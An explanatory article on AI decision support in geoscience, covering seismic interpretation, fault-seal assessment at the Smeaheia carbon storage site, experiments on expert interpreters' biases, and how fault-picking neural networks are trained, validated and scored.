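# AI decision support for geoscientists: validation, expert oversight and the risk of reinforcing bias

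## What geoscientists infer from indirect data, and what AI tools add

AI decision support for geoscientists is software, mostly built on machine learning, that gives an expert a prediction, ranking or recommendation about the Earth and leaves the decision to the expert. Researchers and companies have built such tools to map rock layers, steer wells, choose ground for mineral exploration and estimate the chance of an aftershock or an eruption. A machine-learning program adjusts itself to fit worked examples, such as images on which someone has already drawn the faults, instead of following rules written by hand. Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding*, reviewed a decade of this work and found that machine learning took a larger share of the research literature every year, but that only fault-finding tools were close to stable, large-scale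 use in engineering practice.

Much of the difficulty comes from having only indirect data. Geoscientists cannot see rock a kilometre down, so they infer what it is like from measurements taken at the surface or in a borehole.

### Seismic images and well logs

The main method for seeing below the surface is reflection seismology, which resembles a ship's sonar. A crew sets off a sound source, such as an air gun at sea or dynamite on land. The waves travel down, and wherever they meet a boundary between two kinds of rock, part of their energy comes back. How much comes back depends on each rock's acoustic impedance, Z, which is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. For a wave that strikes the boundary head-on, the ratio of the reflected to the incoming amplitude is

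R = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁),

where Z₁ belongs to the upper rock and Z₂ to the lower one. Two rocks of equal impedance return no echo, however much they differ otherwise.

Rows of receivers record the echoes as traces, each a curve of echo strength against time. Specialists then filter out noise and apply migration, which moves each echo from the place where the receivers recorded it to the place where the reflection happened. The vertical axis of the resulting image is often still time. Because the wave travels down and back, an echo that arrives after t seconds comes from a depth of vt/2, where v is the speed of sound in the rock above. Crews can measure that speed in wells but must estimate it between them. An echo after one second puts a boundary at 1,200 metres if the speed is 2,400 metres per second, and at 1,300 metres if it is 2,600.

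Seismic interpretation turns this image into a model of the rock. A horizon is a strong reflection that the interpreter follows across the image and takes to be the top of a particular layer. A fault is a surface across which rock layers have slid out of line, and it appears as a row of breaks where horizons stop and resume higher or lower. The vertical part of the offset is the throw. Interpreters mark, or "pick", horizons and faults mostly on one vertical slice of the image at a time.

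Wells are the other main source of evidence. A well log is a continuous record of rock properties, made by an instrument as it moves through a borehole. A gamma-ray log, for instance, records natural radioactivity, which is usually higher in clay-rich shale than in clean sandstone. Logs resolve much finer detail than a seismic image and let the interpreter match a reflection to a known layer, but they describe only the rock close to the borehole.

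### Why several models fit the same data

Seismic imaging is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine a single, stable answer. Dou and colleagues attribute this to three physical limits: coverage, bandwidth and noise. Receivers occupy only part of the surface, so some structures return few echoes to them. The source produces a limited range of frequencies, and the wavelength sets the size of the smallest feature the image can resolve. Noise hides some of the remaining information.

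The same seismic response can match several geological situations. A blurred strip between two well-imaged blocks might be one large fault, several small ones, or unbroken rock that was poorly imaged. More computing power cannot resolve this ambiguity if the recording lacks the necessary information. Interpreters working manually then rely on their knowledge of how rocks usually break, while a trained AI tool relies on patterns that were common in its training examples. Both involve assumptions about geology, but it is easier to question an interpreter about theirs.

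### One decision: will a fault hold carbon dioxide?

Smeaheia, in the Norwegian North Sea, is a candidate site for storing carbon dioxide. The plan is to inject the gas into sandstone about 1,200 metres down, under a cap of mudstone. One of the site's structures, Alpha, ends against the large Vette fault, so anyone planning to use it has to judge whether the fault would let the gas out. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a similar judgment, as applicants for storage projects must describe known or suspected faults and determine that they would not interfere with containment.

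Gas can get past a fault by crossing it or travelling up it. In *Derisking the Smeaheia Fault Block*, Mulrooney (2020) explains that gas cannot cross where the sandstone faces a tight rock on the other side, or where the fault has dragged in enough clay to block the pores. Gas can travel up the fault if injection raises the pressure until the fault slips and opens.

In *Fault interpretation uncertainties using seismic data, and the effects on fault seal*, Michie, Mulrooney and Braathen (2021) repeated their whole analysis with different choices at the interpretation step, which makes it unusually easy to follow how the data led to the answer. They used a seismic survey of 442 square kilometres, with a resolution of about 16 metres at the level of the sandstone, and speed measurements from 15 wells. They picked five horizons, then picked the fault six times, at line spacings from 25 metres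 (every line) to 800 metres, and used software to join each set of fault picks into a surface.

Two calculations followed. For leakage across the fault, they converted the gamma-ray log of one nearby well into clay content and worked out the shale gouge ratio, an estimate of how much clay the fault contains:

shale gouge ratio = sum of (clay fraction × layer thickness) / throw.

The ratio is the total thickness of clay in the layers that have slid past a given point, divided by the fault's throw. If the throw is 100 metres, and 40 metres of shale with 80% clay and 60 metres of sandstone with 10% clay have slid past, the layers contribute 32 and 6 metres of clay, and the ratio is 38%. A higher ratio generally means a better seal. The assessment of leakage up the fault combined the slope and direction of the fault surface with the stresses in the rock. One of the measures used, slip tendency,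 is the stress pushing along the fault divided by the stress clamping it shut. Faults generally slip when this reaches about 0.6.

The clay estimate in the sandstone stayed at about 40 to 50% whether the picks were 25 or 800 metres apart, but predicted stability changed a great deal. With picks on every line, one measure put a large part of the fault past the point of failure. At 800 metres, the surface was smooth and the fault looked much safer. Neither version is clearly right, because wide spacing removes real bends while close spacing adds small inconsistencies from picking each line by hand. Michie and colleagues recommended 100 metres as a compromise for this fault surface. They also had two interpreters of similar experience pick the fault at the same 50-metre spacing, and one of the resulting surfaces was closer to failure than the other. Where the image was blurred, the two had placed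 the fault on different sides of a wide broken zone.

Finally, a company decides whether to drill, inject or abandon the project, considering finances and customers as well as geology. By then, very little of the uncertainty in the picks is visible. For example, a manager cannot tell from a coloured map of fault stability how far apart someone spaced the picks three steps earlier.

### Where a tool can enter

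Software can be used at several points in this chain. In labelling, it marks features in the data, as an interpreter would. *De-risking overburden and caprocks for CO2 storage using machine-learning seismic fault attributes* (2025) describes a network, trained on artificial seismic images, that gave each pixel of a Smeaheia survey a fault score between 0 and 1. In prediction, software estimates something that nobody has marked or measured. *DeFault* (2023) presents a method for delineating faults from the seismic monitoring records of a carbon dioxide storage site at Decatur, Illinois. Software can also rank faults. *De-risking fault leakage risk and containment integrity for subsurface storage applications* (Bisdom and Chan, 2024) describes a probabilistic calculation that ordered the Decatur faults by containment risk.

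A recommendation suggests what the expert should do next. *How can geologic decision-making under uncertainty be improved?* (Wilson, Bond and Shipley, 2019) describes hypothetical software that would track the displacement an interpreter assigns to a fault from slice to slice, flag a value inconsistent with a neighbouring fault, and prompt the interpreter to consider another interpretation.

An AI tool used early in an interpretation affects all the later steps. *How Fault Interpretation Method may Influence the Assessment* (2021) reports that poorly imaged faults picked by a neural network had rougher surfaces than those picked manually. The network did not assess stability, but the later stability calculation rated its fault surfaces as less stable than the manual ones.

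### Validation, audit and oversight

Validation tests whether a tool works. An audit checks whether someone can trace a particular result back to the data, the software version and the human edits behind it. Oversight requires that a person can overrule the tool in time and with good reason. A tool can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, a fault map can be fully documented and still be wrong, and an accurate network may leave no record of why it drew a fault where it did. An expert who has full authority to reject a result, but only ten minutes to do so and no access to the seismic image, has to rely mostly on trust.

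Validation starts from labels, the answers attached to the examples that train or test a model. In seismic work a label is usually one interpreter's judgement, like either of the two versions of the Vette fault, rather than a measurement. Ground truth, the actual state of the subsurface, is fully known only for artificial data. For real data it is known only at the isolated points where someone has drilled. A high score against labels therefore means the tool agrees with an interpreter. The fault scores at Smeaheia were checked this way and aligned well with manual interpretations.

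The score also needs a baseline, a simple or established method that the new model has to beat. For a fault-finding network, the natural baseline is variance, a standard calculation of how much neighbouring traces differ. A network that scores no better than variance adds expense without improving fault detection.

Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score. This happens easily with seismic volumes because slices 25 metres apart look almost alike. If a developer trains on the odd-numbered slices and tests on the even ones, the model can score well by nearly copying its training examples. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a network trained on gently tilted North Sea layers may fail on a survey full of salt domes. Dou and colleagues report that most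 current models need retuning for each new survey before their accuracy is acceptable.

The most convincing evidence comes from prospective tests, which compare a model's predictions with events that happen after the model is fixed. For example, a team can write down the predicted depth of the cap rock before the drill reaches it. When waiting would take too long, researchers run a pseudo-prospective test. They withhold past events, such as the last ten years of eruptions, and have the model forecast them.

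Smeaheia comes close to being a prospective test of a human inference. Mulrooney argued in 2020 that the block had probably lost pressure, because sandstone faces sandstone across a gap in the Vette fault and the neighbouring Troll East gas field had been producing for more than 25 years. Later pressure measurements in two wells showed depletion in both, greatest in the main storage sandstone, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *The wells 32/7-1 and 32/4-4 proved suitable properties* (2025). The inference was correct, but one correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

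Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated volcano model gives a 10% chance of eruption on each of a hundred days, eruptions should occur on about ten of them. A fault score of 0.7 can be read as a probability only if roughly seven in ten pixels with that score lie on real faults, and no one can drill enough holes to check.

Oversight depends on how experts respond to a tool's answer. Anchoring means staying too close to a first idea when new evidence arrives. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts interpreted a seismic volume, then received additional well data and made only minor changes. One changed nothing and remarked, "looks like I had it nailed". Confirmation bias means seeking or favouring evidence for what one already believes, as when a geologist who expects a fault to seal studies the clay-rich stretches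 and pays less attention to the sandy ones. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, as when an interpreter keeps a fault the tool has marked even though a well through that spot found the layers unbroken.

Experts can equally make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Wilson and colleagues discussed a survey drone that would propose its own route, and insisted that experts stay free to ignore the proposal. They added that experts who do not know how the software chooses a route may distrust good suggestions and follow bad ones. Experts therefore need a way to judge when to overrule the software, as well as the freedom to do so.

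### Why checking is harder here than elsewhere

Most geological interpretations cannot be tested as directly as AI-written code, which a programmer can run to see whether it works. The survey of the Vette fault covers 442 square kilometres, while a well samples a column of rock only a few tens of centimetres wide. Dou and colleagues call an objective ground truth for field data unattainable. Artificial images have known correct answers, but they leave out much of the variety of real rock, so a tool that does well on them may do worse in the field.

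Geoscientists' inferences are checked late, if at all. Wells measured the pressure at Smeaheia more than four years after Mulrooney's inference, which is quick for this field. To help against climate change, carbon dioxide has to stay underground for 10,000 years with less than 0.01% leaking out each year, according to Miocic, Gilfillan and colleagues (2019) in *420,000 year assessment of fault leakage rates*. No validation study will run that long. Even thorough preparation leaves surprises. At Snøhvit, a Norwegian storage site that specialists had studied about as thoroughly as their methods allowed, pressure rose quickly just two years after the site came into use, according to the Australian news site RenewEconomy.

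The wells used as checks are also a biased sample, because companies drill where they hope to find something. The first wells into the Smeaheia structures were drilled for oil and gas, at spots where the shape of the layers suggested a trap, but found water. Good performance at existing wells is therefore weaker evidence that a tool will perform well on the ground between them.

If a tool rates a fault as leaky and the company goes elsewhere, nobody learns whether the fault would have held. Commercial decisions can also leave predictions untested. Ocean Energy Resources' *Equinor steps back from CCS Expansion* (2026) reports that Equinor, the company behind the Smeaheia project, is holding off on committing capital to new carbon storage projects until demand and returns improve. If Smeaheia is among the delayed projects, gas injection will not test the stability maps of the Vette fault until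 the project goes ahead.

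## How expert interpreters disagree: experiments without AI

Michie's two interpreters placed the Vette fault on different sides of a blurred zone, but their disagreement might have been specific to that fault or that pair of people. Other researchers have given the same data to dozens or hundreds of geoscientists and compared the answers. Clare Bond, a structural geologist now at the University of Aberdeen, worked on most of these experiments, none of which involved AI. They matter for judging AI tools because the fair comparison is with unaided experts, whose interpretations are far from perfect.

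### One image, 412 interpretations

For *What do you think this is?* (2007), Bond, Gibbs and colleagues made an artificial seismic image of geology they already knew. In modelling software, they stretched a stack of flat layers so that a fault formed and one side slid down. They then squeezed the model until the same fault moved back the other way, a history geologists call inversion, and computed the image from the finished cross-section. In 2005 and 2006, they gave printed copies to 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East, and asked each for a single interpretation.

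Only 21% of participants showed inversion anywhere in the section, and 10% showed it on a single fault, as in the model. The most common answer was thrusting (26%), in which squeezing pushes one block up over another. Others saw only stretching (6%), rising bodies of salt or mud (8%) or sideways slip (2%), and a few saw a buried reef. Only 23% marked all three main strands of the fault, while 62% marked a patch with almost no signal, which in the model held a small branch of the fault. Many drew rising gas, salt or mud there, and an oil company could take a drawing of gas as a reason to drill.

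Bond and colleagues concluded that 79% of participants had applied the wrong concept. This is a little harsh, because the figure includes the 32% whose drawings had too few arrows, labels or offset layers to show what setting they had in mind. Among the answers the researchers could classify, about 31% showed inversion. The researchers also designed the image to allow several geologically sound interpretations, so a thrust interpretation could be good work without matching the model.

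The researchers also asked for each person's main specialism, to see whether people tend to find what they know.

| Specialism | Specialists who gave the matching answer | Other participants who gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusting | 29% | 27% |
| Inversion | 25% | 20% |
| Rising salt or mud | 13% | 7% |
| Stretching | 10% | 3% |
| Sideways slip | 0% | 3% |

Most of the differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and not all statistically significant. Individual cases are more striking. Two people with over 15 years' experience marked the same features as faults, although the model had no faults there. The thrust specialist called them thrusts, and the specialist in stretched crust called them stretching faults.

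Wilson and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of availability bias, the tendency to judge by whatever comes most easily to mind. The group figures support only a weak version of that claim. Participants with more than 15 years in the field did no better than students, with 76% of each group answering incorrectly.

### What the successful interpreters did

The number of techniques participants used predicted success better. Of the 176 who used only one, such as tracing faults or following layers, 13% found the inversion, compared with 25% of the 202 who used two and 52% of the 31 who used three.

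Bond, Lunn and colleagues (2012), in *What makes an expert effective at interpreting seismic images?*, found that experts did especially well when they checked whether the structure could have formed through a plausible series of movements, for instance by sketching the layers before and after each stage of faulting. Only 18 of the 184 experts did this, and 17 of them identified the inversion, compared with just over a third of the whole group. Experts with a master's degree or doctorate also did better, regardless of their years of experience.

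One group of experts was about three times as likely as the others to give a right answer, although the paper's odds ratio is about 40. That group had 17 right answers to one wrong answer, which gives odds of 17. The other experts had roughly three right answers for every seven wrong ones, which gives odds of about 0.42. Dividing 17 by 0.42 gives the odds ratio of about 40, which is easy to misread as "40 times more likely".

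There are two reasons for caution. The 184 experts were those of the original 412 who considered themselves proficient in structural geology, so this was a second analysis of the same drawings. The scoring may also have favoured experts who sketched the fault's history, because their sketches showed clearly which way it had moved, while the answer of someone who had the same idea but didn't record it could be classed as unclear.

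In *Structural model creation*, Bond, Johnson and Ellis (2015) used different data from the same model. They gave 19 geoscientists at a workshop in Denver data from 11 boreholes, some surface measurements and 20 minutes to draw the cross-section. Thirteen of the 19 drew an inversion. The researchers suggest that a seismic image looks complete, so people can follow a bright line across it without asking what it means, whereas joining two boreholes across blank paper forces them to think about how the structure formed. They therefore propose giving interpreters the borehole data first and the seismic image later.

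Other explanations fit too. The boreholes came with rock units coloured in and faults already identified. The participants were mainly mining geologists, and a quarter of them worked mostly in areas that had deformed more than once, as the model had. Only two of the 19 left any written evidence of considering how the structure evolved. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

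Good interpreters may simply think about evolution more, so none of this establishes that doing so improves an interpretation. Macrae, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*, tested whether it does in a randomised trial. They used a real image from the North Sea with no known answer, and asked five leading experts to interpret it and list the key features of their interpretations. All five interpretations differed, though each was geologically valid. Participants scored points for reproducing features from at least one expert's interpretation.

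The trial involved 49 geoscientists from four oil and gas companies. Managers divided them randomly into two groups and gave one group an extra instruction to focus on the geological evolution of the section and summarise it in writing. That group identified an average of 4.12 key features, against 2.54 for the control group, a 62% improvement (p = 0.002). Its members also had less experience, a median of 14 years against 20.5, and took less time.

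Afterwards, 83% of the control group said they had considered the section's evolution, but only one person had left any evidence of doing so. Someone overseeing an AI tool could also sincerely report a check that never took place, so a written record of the check is better evidence than a signature. The trial leaves some uncertainty about what helped. Only 14 of the 25 people given the extra instruction described the evolution, and the score measured how closely interpretations matched those of experts, who may have been wrong.

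### First ideas and presentation

In an experiment by Rankey and Mitchell (2003), six interpreters, including the one who "had it nailed", barely changed their minds after seeing well data. *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data* (Alcalde, Bond and colleagues, 2019) reports that the well data had changed the predicted porosity and the predicted share of usable reservoir rock in ways that did not fit their first interpretations. This is the most direct evidence of anchoring in seismic interpretation, but it comes from only six people.

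Alcalde and colleagues looked for anchoring within a single sitting. They gave 161 students in the UK, France and Spain a seismic section from off north-west Australia and asked them to mark the main faults and a horizon showing the offset. Software often stretches such images vertically to fit a screen, which makes every slope look steeper. About half the students received a version stretched to twice its true height, and the rest received one stretched to four times its true height.

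The amount of stretching made little difference. With either version, about a third of the students who showed a direction of movement drew reverse faults, in which the upper block moves up, and the rest drew normal faults, in which it moves down. The direction they thought the faults sloped mattered much more. Of the 36 students who drew faults sloping left, 35 made them normal. Of the 55 who drew them sloping right, 31 made them reverse. The other 24 made them normal, which often forced horizons to cut across visible reflections. The published interpretation has normal faults sloping left, but most students drew faults sloping right.

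Alcalde and colleagues concluded that an early choice of slope anchored the rest of the drawing, but they saw only the finished drawings and had to infer the order of decisions. Geometry also explains some of the pattern, because the position of the faults limits how anyone can draw the layers between them. The horizons that cut across reflections are better evidence of anchoring, since the students who drew them kept their first idea even where the image contradicted it.

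Those first ideas come partly from training. In *The importance of structural model availability on seismic interpretation*, Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2017) counted the faults illustrated in ten structural geology textbooks and found 429 normal faults, 380 reverse faults and only 11 inverted faults. They also had about 70 master's students interpret a section before and after a two-week course that covered a wider range of structures. The share of inverted faults in the students' interpretations rose from 23% to 39%. The researchers had no control group and did not score correctness, so the course may have broadened the students' ideas without making their interpretations more accurate. A neural network trained on examples as unbalanced as the textbooks could also miss inverted faults.

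The appearance of a finished interpretation seems to matter less. Alcalde, Bond and Randle (2017), in *Framing bias*, asked 761 people online to rate their confidence in published interpretations from 1 to 10. They altered one aspect of the presentation at a time, such as the thickness of the lines or the use of question marks. Across 4,038 ratings, these changes had a modest effect on confidence compared with the quality of the data and the interpretation. Average confidence was higher when the seismic image was visible behind the drawn lines, at 5.8 against 5.4 in one test and 6.2 against 5.3 in another. Showing the image also makes an interpretation easier to check, though the experiment could not show whether the extra confidence was deserved.

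Framing can have a larger effect when people choose between risks. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment on waste storage, flood protection and volcano monitoring, in which participants' choices depended on whether the options were worded as a chance of success or of failure. Professional geoscientists were as susceptible as students. In a longer volcano exercise, the effect appeared on paper but not on a computer that displayed the readings as text. It appeared again in a later study when the computer displayed them as graphs. Designers of warning systems would therefore need to test the display as well as the forecast.

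### Seventy-eight interpretations of the Gullfaks field

Interpretations can differ even when people have a full 3-D survey, which contains far more data than a single slice. *Quantification of uncertainty in 3-D seismic interpretation* (Schaaf and Bond, 2019) compared 78 interpretations of part of the Gullfaks oil field in the North Sea. The interpreters were final-year undergraduates using standard industry software and data from 14 wells. The structure is fairly simple, a row of tilted blocks separated by faults, but the students arranged the main faults in 11 different ways. The most common arrangement differed from the one in a published expert interpretation. These differences matter in practice because the way faults connect determines how many separate compartments a reservoir has and how fluids move between them.

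The students also disagreed about where each fault was. The standard deviation of their placements was 384 metres for the most consistently placed of the three main faults and 791 metres for the least. The spread increased with depth and was larger where the image was poor. Estimates of throw also varied, and this uncertainty affects the shale gouge ratio and any judgement about whether a fault will seal.

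Even in noisy areas, the students' choices were not random. They seem to have extended faults from clearer areas nearby and kept to common fault shapes. Schaaf and Bond thought this would be difficult for machine learning. In 2019, neural networks were doing well on clean artificial images, but they relied on patterns learned from training data and had no geological reasoning to use where the image was poor. Schaaf and Bond suggested building in geological rules, or training networks on clean images paired with artificially noisy copies.

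If a developer used one of these 78 interpretations as labels to train and test a network, the network would learn one of 11 fault arrangements, and the test would count the other ten as errors. Schaaf and Bond acknowledge that undergraduates probably disagree more than professionals would. However, similar disagreement appears in crowdsourced fault labels, which the next section discusses.

### How close the tests come to real work

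The 21% success rate applies to one artificial image designed to be hard to interpret. Bond and colleagues suspect that the image looked more like thrusting than it should have. A different structure would have given a different figure, so the 21% can't be fairly compared with a neural network's score on other data. The experts and the network would need to interpret the same image.

The tasks were also short. In Macrae and colleagues' survey of 444 geoscientists, which preceded the trial, participants spent a median of ten minutes on the image. Working interpreters can collect more data or try a restoration, which means undoing the fault movements in software to see whether the layers fit back together, but in practice they may not. Bond said in CSEG Recorder's *Interview with Clare Bond* that companies used such checks only in special cases.

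Working interpreters also know where their data come from, while many participants in the 2007 experiment had to ask where the image was from. Location is useful evidence because some structures are much more common in certain regions. It can also become an anchor, for example when an interpreter expects salt structures in the Gulf of Mexico and considers nothing else.

Several of the experiments used only students, and it is hard to say how much this matters. Students did as well as experienced interpreters on the 2007 image. But in the 2016 survey, specialists in structural geology and people who frequently used seismic images scored higher, even after the researchers allowed for other differences.

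Perhaps the largest gap is that the participants worked alone, while companies use teams and reviewers. Teams may catch individual errors, but they can also add their own. Wilson and colleagues describe an exercise by Polson and Curtis (2010) in which four experts estimated the probability that a fault existed, then discussed it and agreed on a joint answer. The group moved towards one member's opinion, and its answer did not reflect the experts' range of views. An exercise with four people cannot show how often this happens, but a team's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people judging independently. Interpretation can also involve a series of choices as new data arrive, and a later section covers how consistent geoscientists are when they steer a well.

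### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In their review, Wilson and colleagues report that biases generally persisted even when experimenters warned people about them, gave feedback, paid for good performance or held people accountable. Polson and Curtis had warned their four experts about common biases before the discussion, and the group still followed one member. Alcalde and colleagues (2019) are more hopeful about raising awareness of bias, but also call for research into which techniques work.

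Considering alternatives has better support. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in 1890 that investigators should develop several hypotheses at once to avoid becoming attached to one. Psychologists have since found that generating alternatives can reduce anchoring and overconfidence. But Wilson and colleagues know of no accepted way to teach the skill to geoscientists, and the method relies on busy people remembering to use it. Bond has also noted that science tends to reward people who argue for a single model.

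Another approach is to use a formula for part of the judgement. In several fields, even simple models that give every relevant factor equal weight have outperformed experts. In one resource-management study, students got better results when they relied on a model than on their own experience. Getting people to use such models is difficult, however. Two studies of EU-funded projects found that few of the intended users adopted them.

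Wilson and colleagues have more confidence in changing the working environment so that people do not have to correct themselves. The strongest evidence for this in seismic interpretation is the trial by Macrae and colleagues, in which the change was one written instruction. The instruction is easy to give and worked with professionals, but the trial tested it on only one image. For group decisions, Wilson and colleagues suggest showing members the average of their separate estimates, so that they can see how far the discussion has moved towards one person's view.

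Bond has proposed a fuller routine, described in the trade magazine AAPG Explorer. Companies would use interpreters with varied backgrounds, expose them to several concepts and withhold the location at first. They would then reveal the location, test the candidate models by restoration and send the result for peer review. These steps are reasonable inferences from the experiments, but the support for them is mostly indirect.

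The evidence is thinnest for digital nudges, the software prompts that Wilson and colleagues favour. Both their examples, the survey drone and the program that flags inconsistent faults, are hypothetical. They warn that a nudge trained on biased data can spread existing biases or introduce new ones, and that software offering only familiar alternatives may narrow an interpreter's thinking. If a developer trained such a tool on the 412 interpretations of Bond's synthetic image, for example, its most likely suggestion would be a thrust.

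## Neural networks that pick faults in seismic images

Dou and colleagues report that deep learning can run several orders of magnitude faster than traditional methods on tasks such as fault detection. But the networks must learn from labels, which come either from software that generates artificial rock models or from human interpreters, who often disagree.

### How a network turns echoes into fault scores

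Most fault-picking networks perform segmentation, assigning every point in an image to a class, here "fault" or "not fault". The input is a seismic volume, a 3D grid of cells called voxels, each holding the strength of the echo from one small piece of ground. A whole survey is too large for a graphics processor's memory, so the software cuts it into tiles, such as cubes 128 voxels on a side. It also rescales the echo strengths to a standard range.

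The network then slides small filters across each tile. A filter is a grid of weights, for example 3 × 3 × 3. At each position, the software multiplies each of the 27 weights by the echo strength under it and adds the results. If the weights are positive on one side and negative on the other, the sum is near zero where a layer continues unbroken and large where it steps up or down. Training sets the weights. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones, so the network can combine small breaks in several layers into evidence for one fault.

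A widely used design, the U-Net, shrinks the tile in stages so that later filters cover a larger part of the image, then enlarges it to full size. Links between the shrinking and enlarging halves carry fine detail across, which helps the network place a fault precisely. The last step gives each voxel a score, p, between 0 and 1. The software joins the tiles, keeps the voxels that score above a chosen threshold and usually thins them to a line or sheet.

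During training, the software compares each score with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. A common choice is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the label says "fault" and 0 if it doesn't. On a labelled fault, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30.

Faults often occupy less than 2% of a volume, so a network that never marks a fault can still classify 98% of voxels correctly. Developers often correct for this by giving fault voxels more weight in the loss. If faults fill 2% of the volume, a fully balanced loss gives each fault voxel 49 times the weight of each non-fault voxel. This helps the network find faults, but it also changes what its scores mean. For a voxel with a 2% chance of lying on a fault, the score that minimises the balanced loss is 0.5. An interpreter who read that score as a 50% probability would overestimate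 the chance of a fault by a factor of 25.

### Synthetic volumes with exact answers

The slow work of labelling 3-D volumes by hand held the field back until 2019, when Xinming Wu and colleagues published FaultSeg3D. They trained a U-Net on about 200 artificial volumes, and it worked well on several real surveys. Dou and colleagues, who include Wu, credit training on artificial volumes more than any network design with making fault-picking networks practical.

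In *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications*, Mosser and Zabihi Naeini (2021) describe a similar method. They first computed 4,000 patterns of fault movement, with displacement greatest at the centre of each fault and zero at its edges. For each training example, their software generated a random stack of layers, shifted it according to one of the patterns and gave the layer boundaries random reflection strengths. It then simulated the echoes of a sound pulse and added noise. Because the software had created the faults, the researchers knew exactly which voxels lay on them. They also included volumes without faults, to discourage false alarms.

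These labels are exact, but the geology is simplified. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini simulated only normal faults, although they note the method could be extended to other kinds. They also computed the echoes one vertical trace at a time. This shortcut leaves out much of the blurring and shadowing around real faults, where interpreters most need help.

Tests on synthetic data can also favour the researchers who made the data. Dou and colleagues compared five fault-picking methods on artificial volumes, using intersection over union, which is the number of voxels that both the network and the correct labels mark as fault divided by the number that either marks. The best version of their own network scored 0.75, against 0.59 for the original FaultSeg3D network. But they had trained their network on volumes from the same generator as the test data, and used the competing networks as their developers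 had released them. Dou and colleagues say the scores rank the methods and do not predict performance in the field, but this difference in training makes even the ranking uncertain.

### One geophysicist, eight practitioners and 26 novices

Human labels have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since they record people's opinions about real images. *CRACKS* (Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2024) measured how much those opinions vary with expertise, using 400 neighbouring slices of the F3 block, a much-studied survey in the Dutch North Sea. The 26 novices came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and watched a five-minute video about faults. The eight practitioners were graduate students who had worked with seismic data but had not specifically labelled faults. The last participant was a geophysicist. Everyone worked on the same slices with the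 same brush tool and marked each fault as certain or uncertain.

Certainty fell as expertise rose. Novices were certain of 48% of the faults they drew, practitioners of 24%, and the geophysicist of about 11% (850 of 7,636, according to the paper's table of label counts). The paper's text instead gives 815 and 14.5% for the geophysicist, but those figures seem to describe only the training data, where the geophysicist drew 815 faults and was certain of 118 (14.5%).

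The researchers did not collect the behavioural data needed to explain the difference. Perhaps the geophysicist noticed more faint faults, or was more aware of how many other things can look like one. Either way, a developer who gave more weight to confident labels would favour the least experienced people.

To check consistency, Prabhushankar and colleagues showed everyone 40 of the slices three times without telling them that the slices were repeated. The geophysicist's drawings were the most consistent. This suggests careful work, but the drawings could still be wrong, because a person can repeat the same mistake.

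They then trained networks on different people's labels and tested them all on 6,821 of the geophysicist's faults. Each network drew a box around each fault it detected. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the geophysicist's box was more than half of their combined area. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed faults and false alarms.

| Labels used for training | Detection score |
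|---|---|
| Geophysicist only (815 faults on 40 slices) | 0.425 |
| One novice (average) | 0.219 |
| One practitioner (average) | 0.278 |
| All novices and practitioners combined | 0.354 |
| One novice, then the geophysicist (average) | 0.460 |
| One practitioner, then the geophysicist (average) | 0.466 |

The geophysicist's 815 labels led to better test results than about 224,000 labels from everyone else combined. Expertise may explain this, but so may the fact that the same geophysicist set the test. A network trained on this person's labels can pick up their habits, such as how far to extend a faint fault or when to split one line into two, and copying them raises its score.

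The increase from 0.425 to 0.466 is also hard to interpret. The networks trained on novices' and practitioners' labels had already processed the test images, though not the geophysicist's labels for them. The researchers did this deliberately, and a company could do the same by paying a crowd to label a whole survey and an expert to label a tenth of it. The comparison is fair for that use, but it is little evidence of how well the network would do on a survey it had never processed.

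All these scores measure agreement with one geophysicist, so they are useful to someone who trusts that expert and wants the same work done faster. But the geophysicist worked from flat images, without well logs or specialist software, and was unsure about 89% of the faults in the full set. The scoring treated certain and uncertain faults alike.

The test also doesn't show how close 0.466 is to human performance. The network would be close if a second geophysicist's labels scored 0.5 against the first's, but far behind if they scored 0.9. Prabhushankar and colleagues add that geophysicists label faults according to their purpose, so someone monitoring earthquakes and someone planning carbon storage might reasonably mark different faults.

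### Scoring a line one pixel wide

Researchers often score the exact shape of a predicted fault with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Here A is the set of pixels the network marked as fault, B is the set the interpreter marked, and |A ∩ B| is the number of pixels in both. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no pixels in common.

Suppose a vertical fault crosses 100 rows of an image. The interpreter draws it one pixel wide in column 50, and the network draws it one pixel wide in column 51. Each line has 100 pixels and they share none, so Dice is 2 × 0 / (100 + 100) = 0. A network that drew the fault in a different part of the image would get the same score. Yet the two lines show the same fault for nearly any practical purpose, because one pixel in the F3 slices is only about 25 metres, while the students in Schaaf and Bond's study differed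 by hundreds of metres.

If both lines are three pixels wide, they share 200 of the 300 pixels in each, and Dice rises to 0.67. If they are five pixels wide, it rises to 0.8. The network is no more accurate, because only the thickness of the lines has changed.

Differences in label thickness affect published comparisons. Quesada, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models*, found that hand-drawn labels in two field datasets were considerably thicker than the labels in FaultSeg3D. Before scoring, they reduced every fault to a thin line and redrew it at a standard width. Without that step, a network tested on thick labels could look better than an equally accurate one tested on thin labels.

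Dice scores can also be too high. If the network draws the fault in the right column but leaves a gap of five pixels, the score is 2 × 95 / (95 + 100) = 0.97, whereas a harmless shift scores zero. In a reservoir model, that gap might join two compartments that the fault separates, which could change how many wells a company drills.

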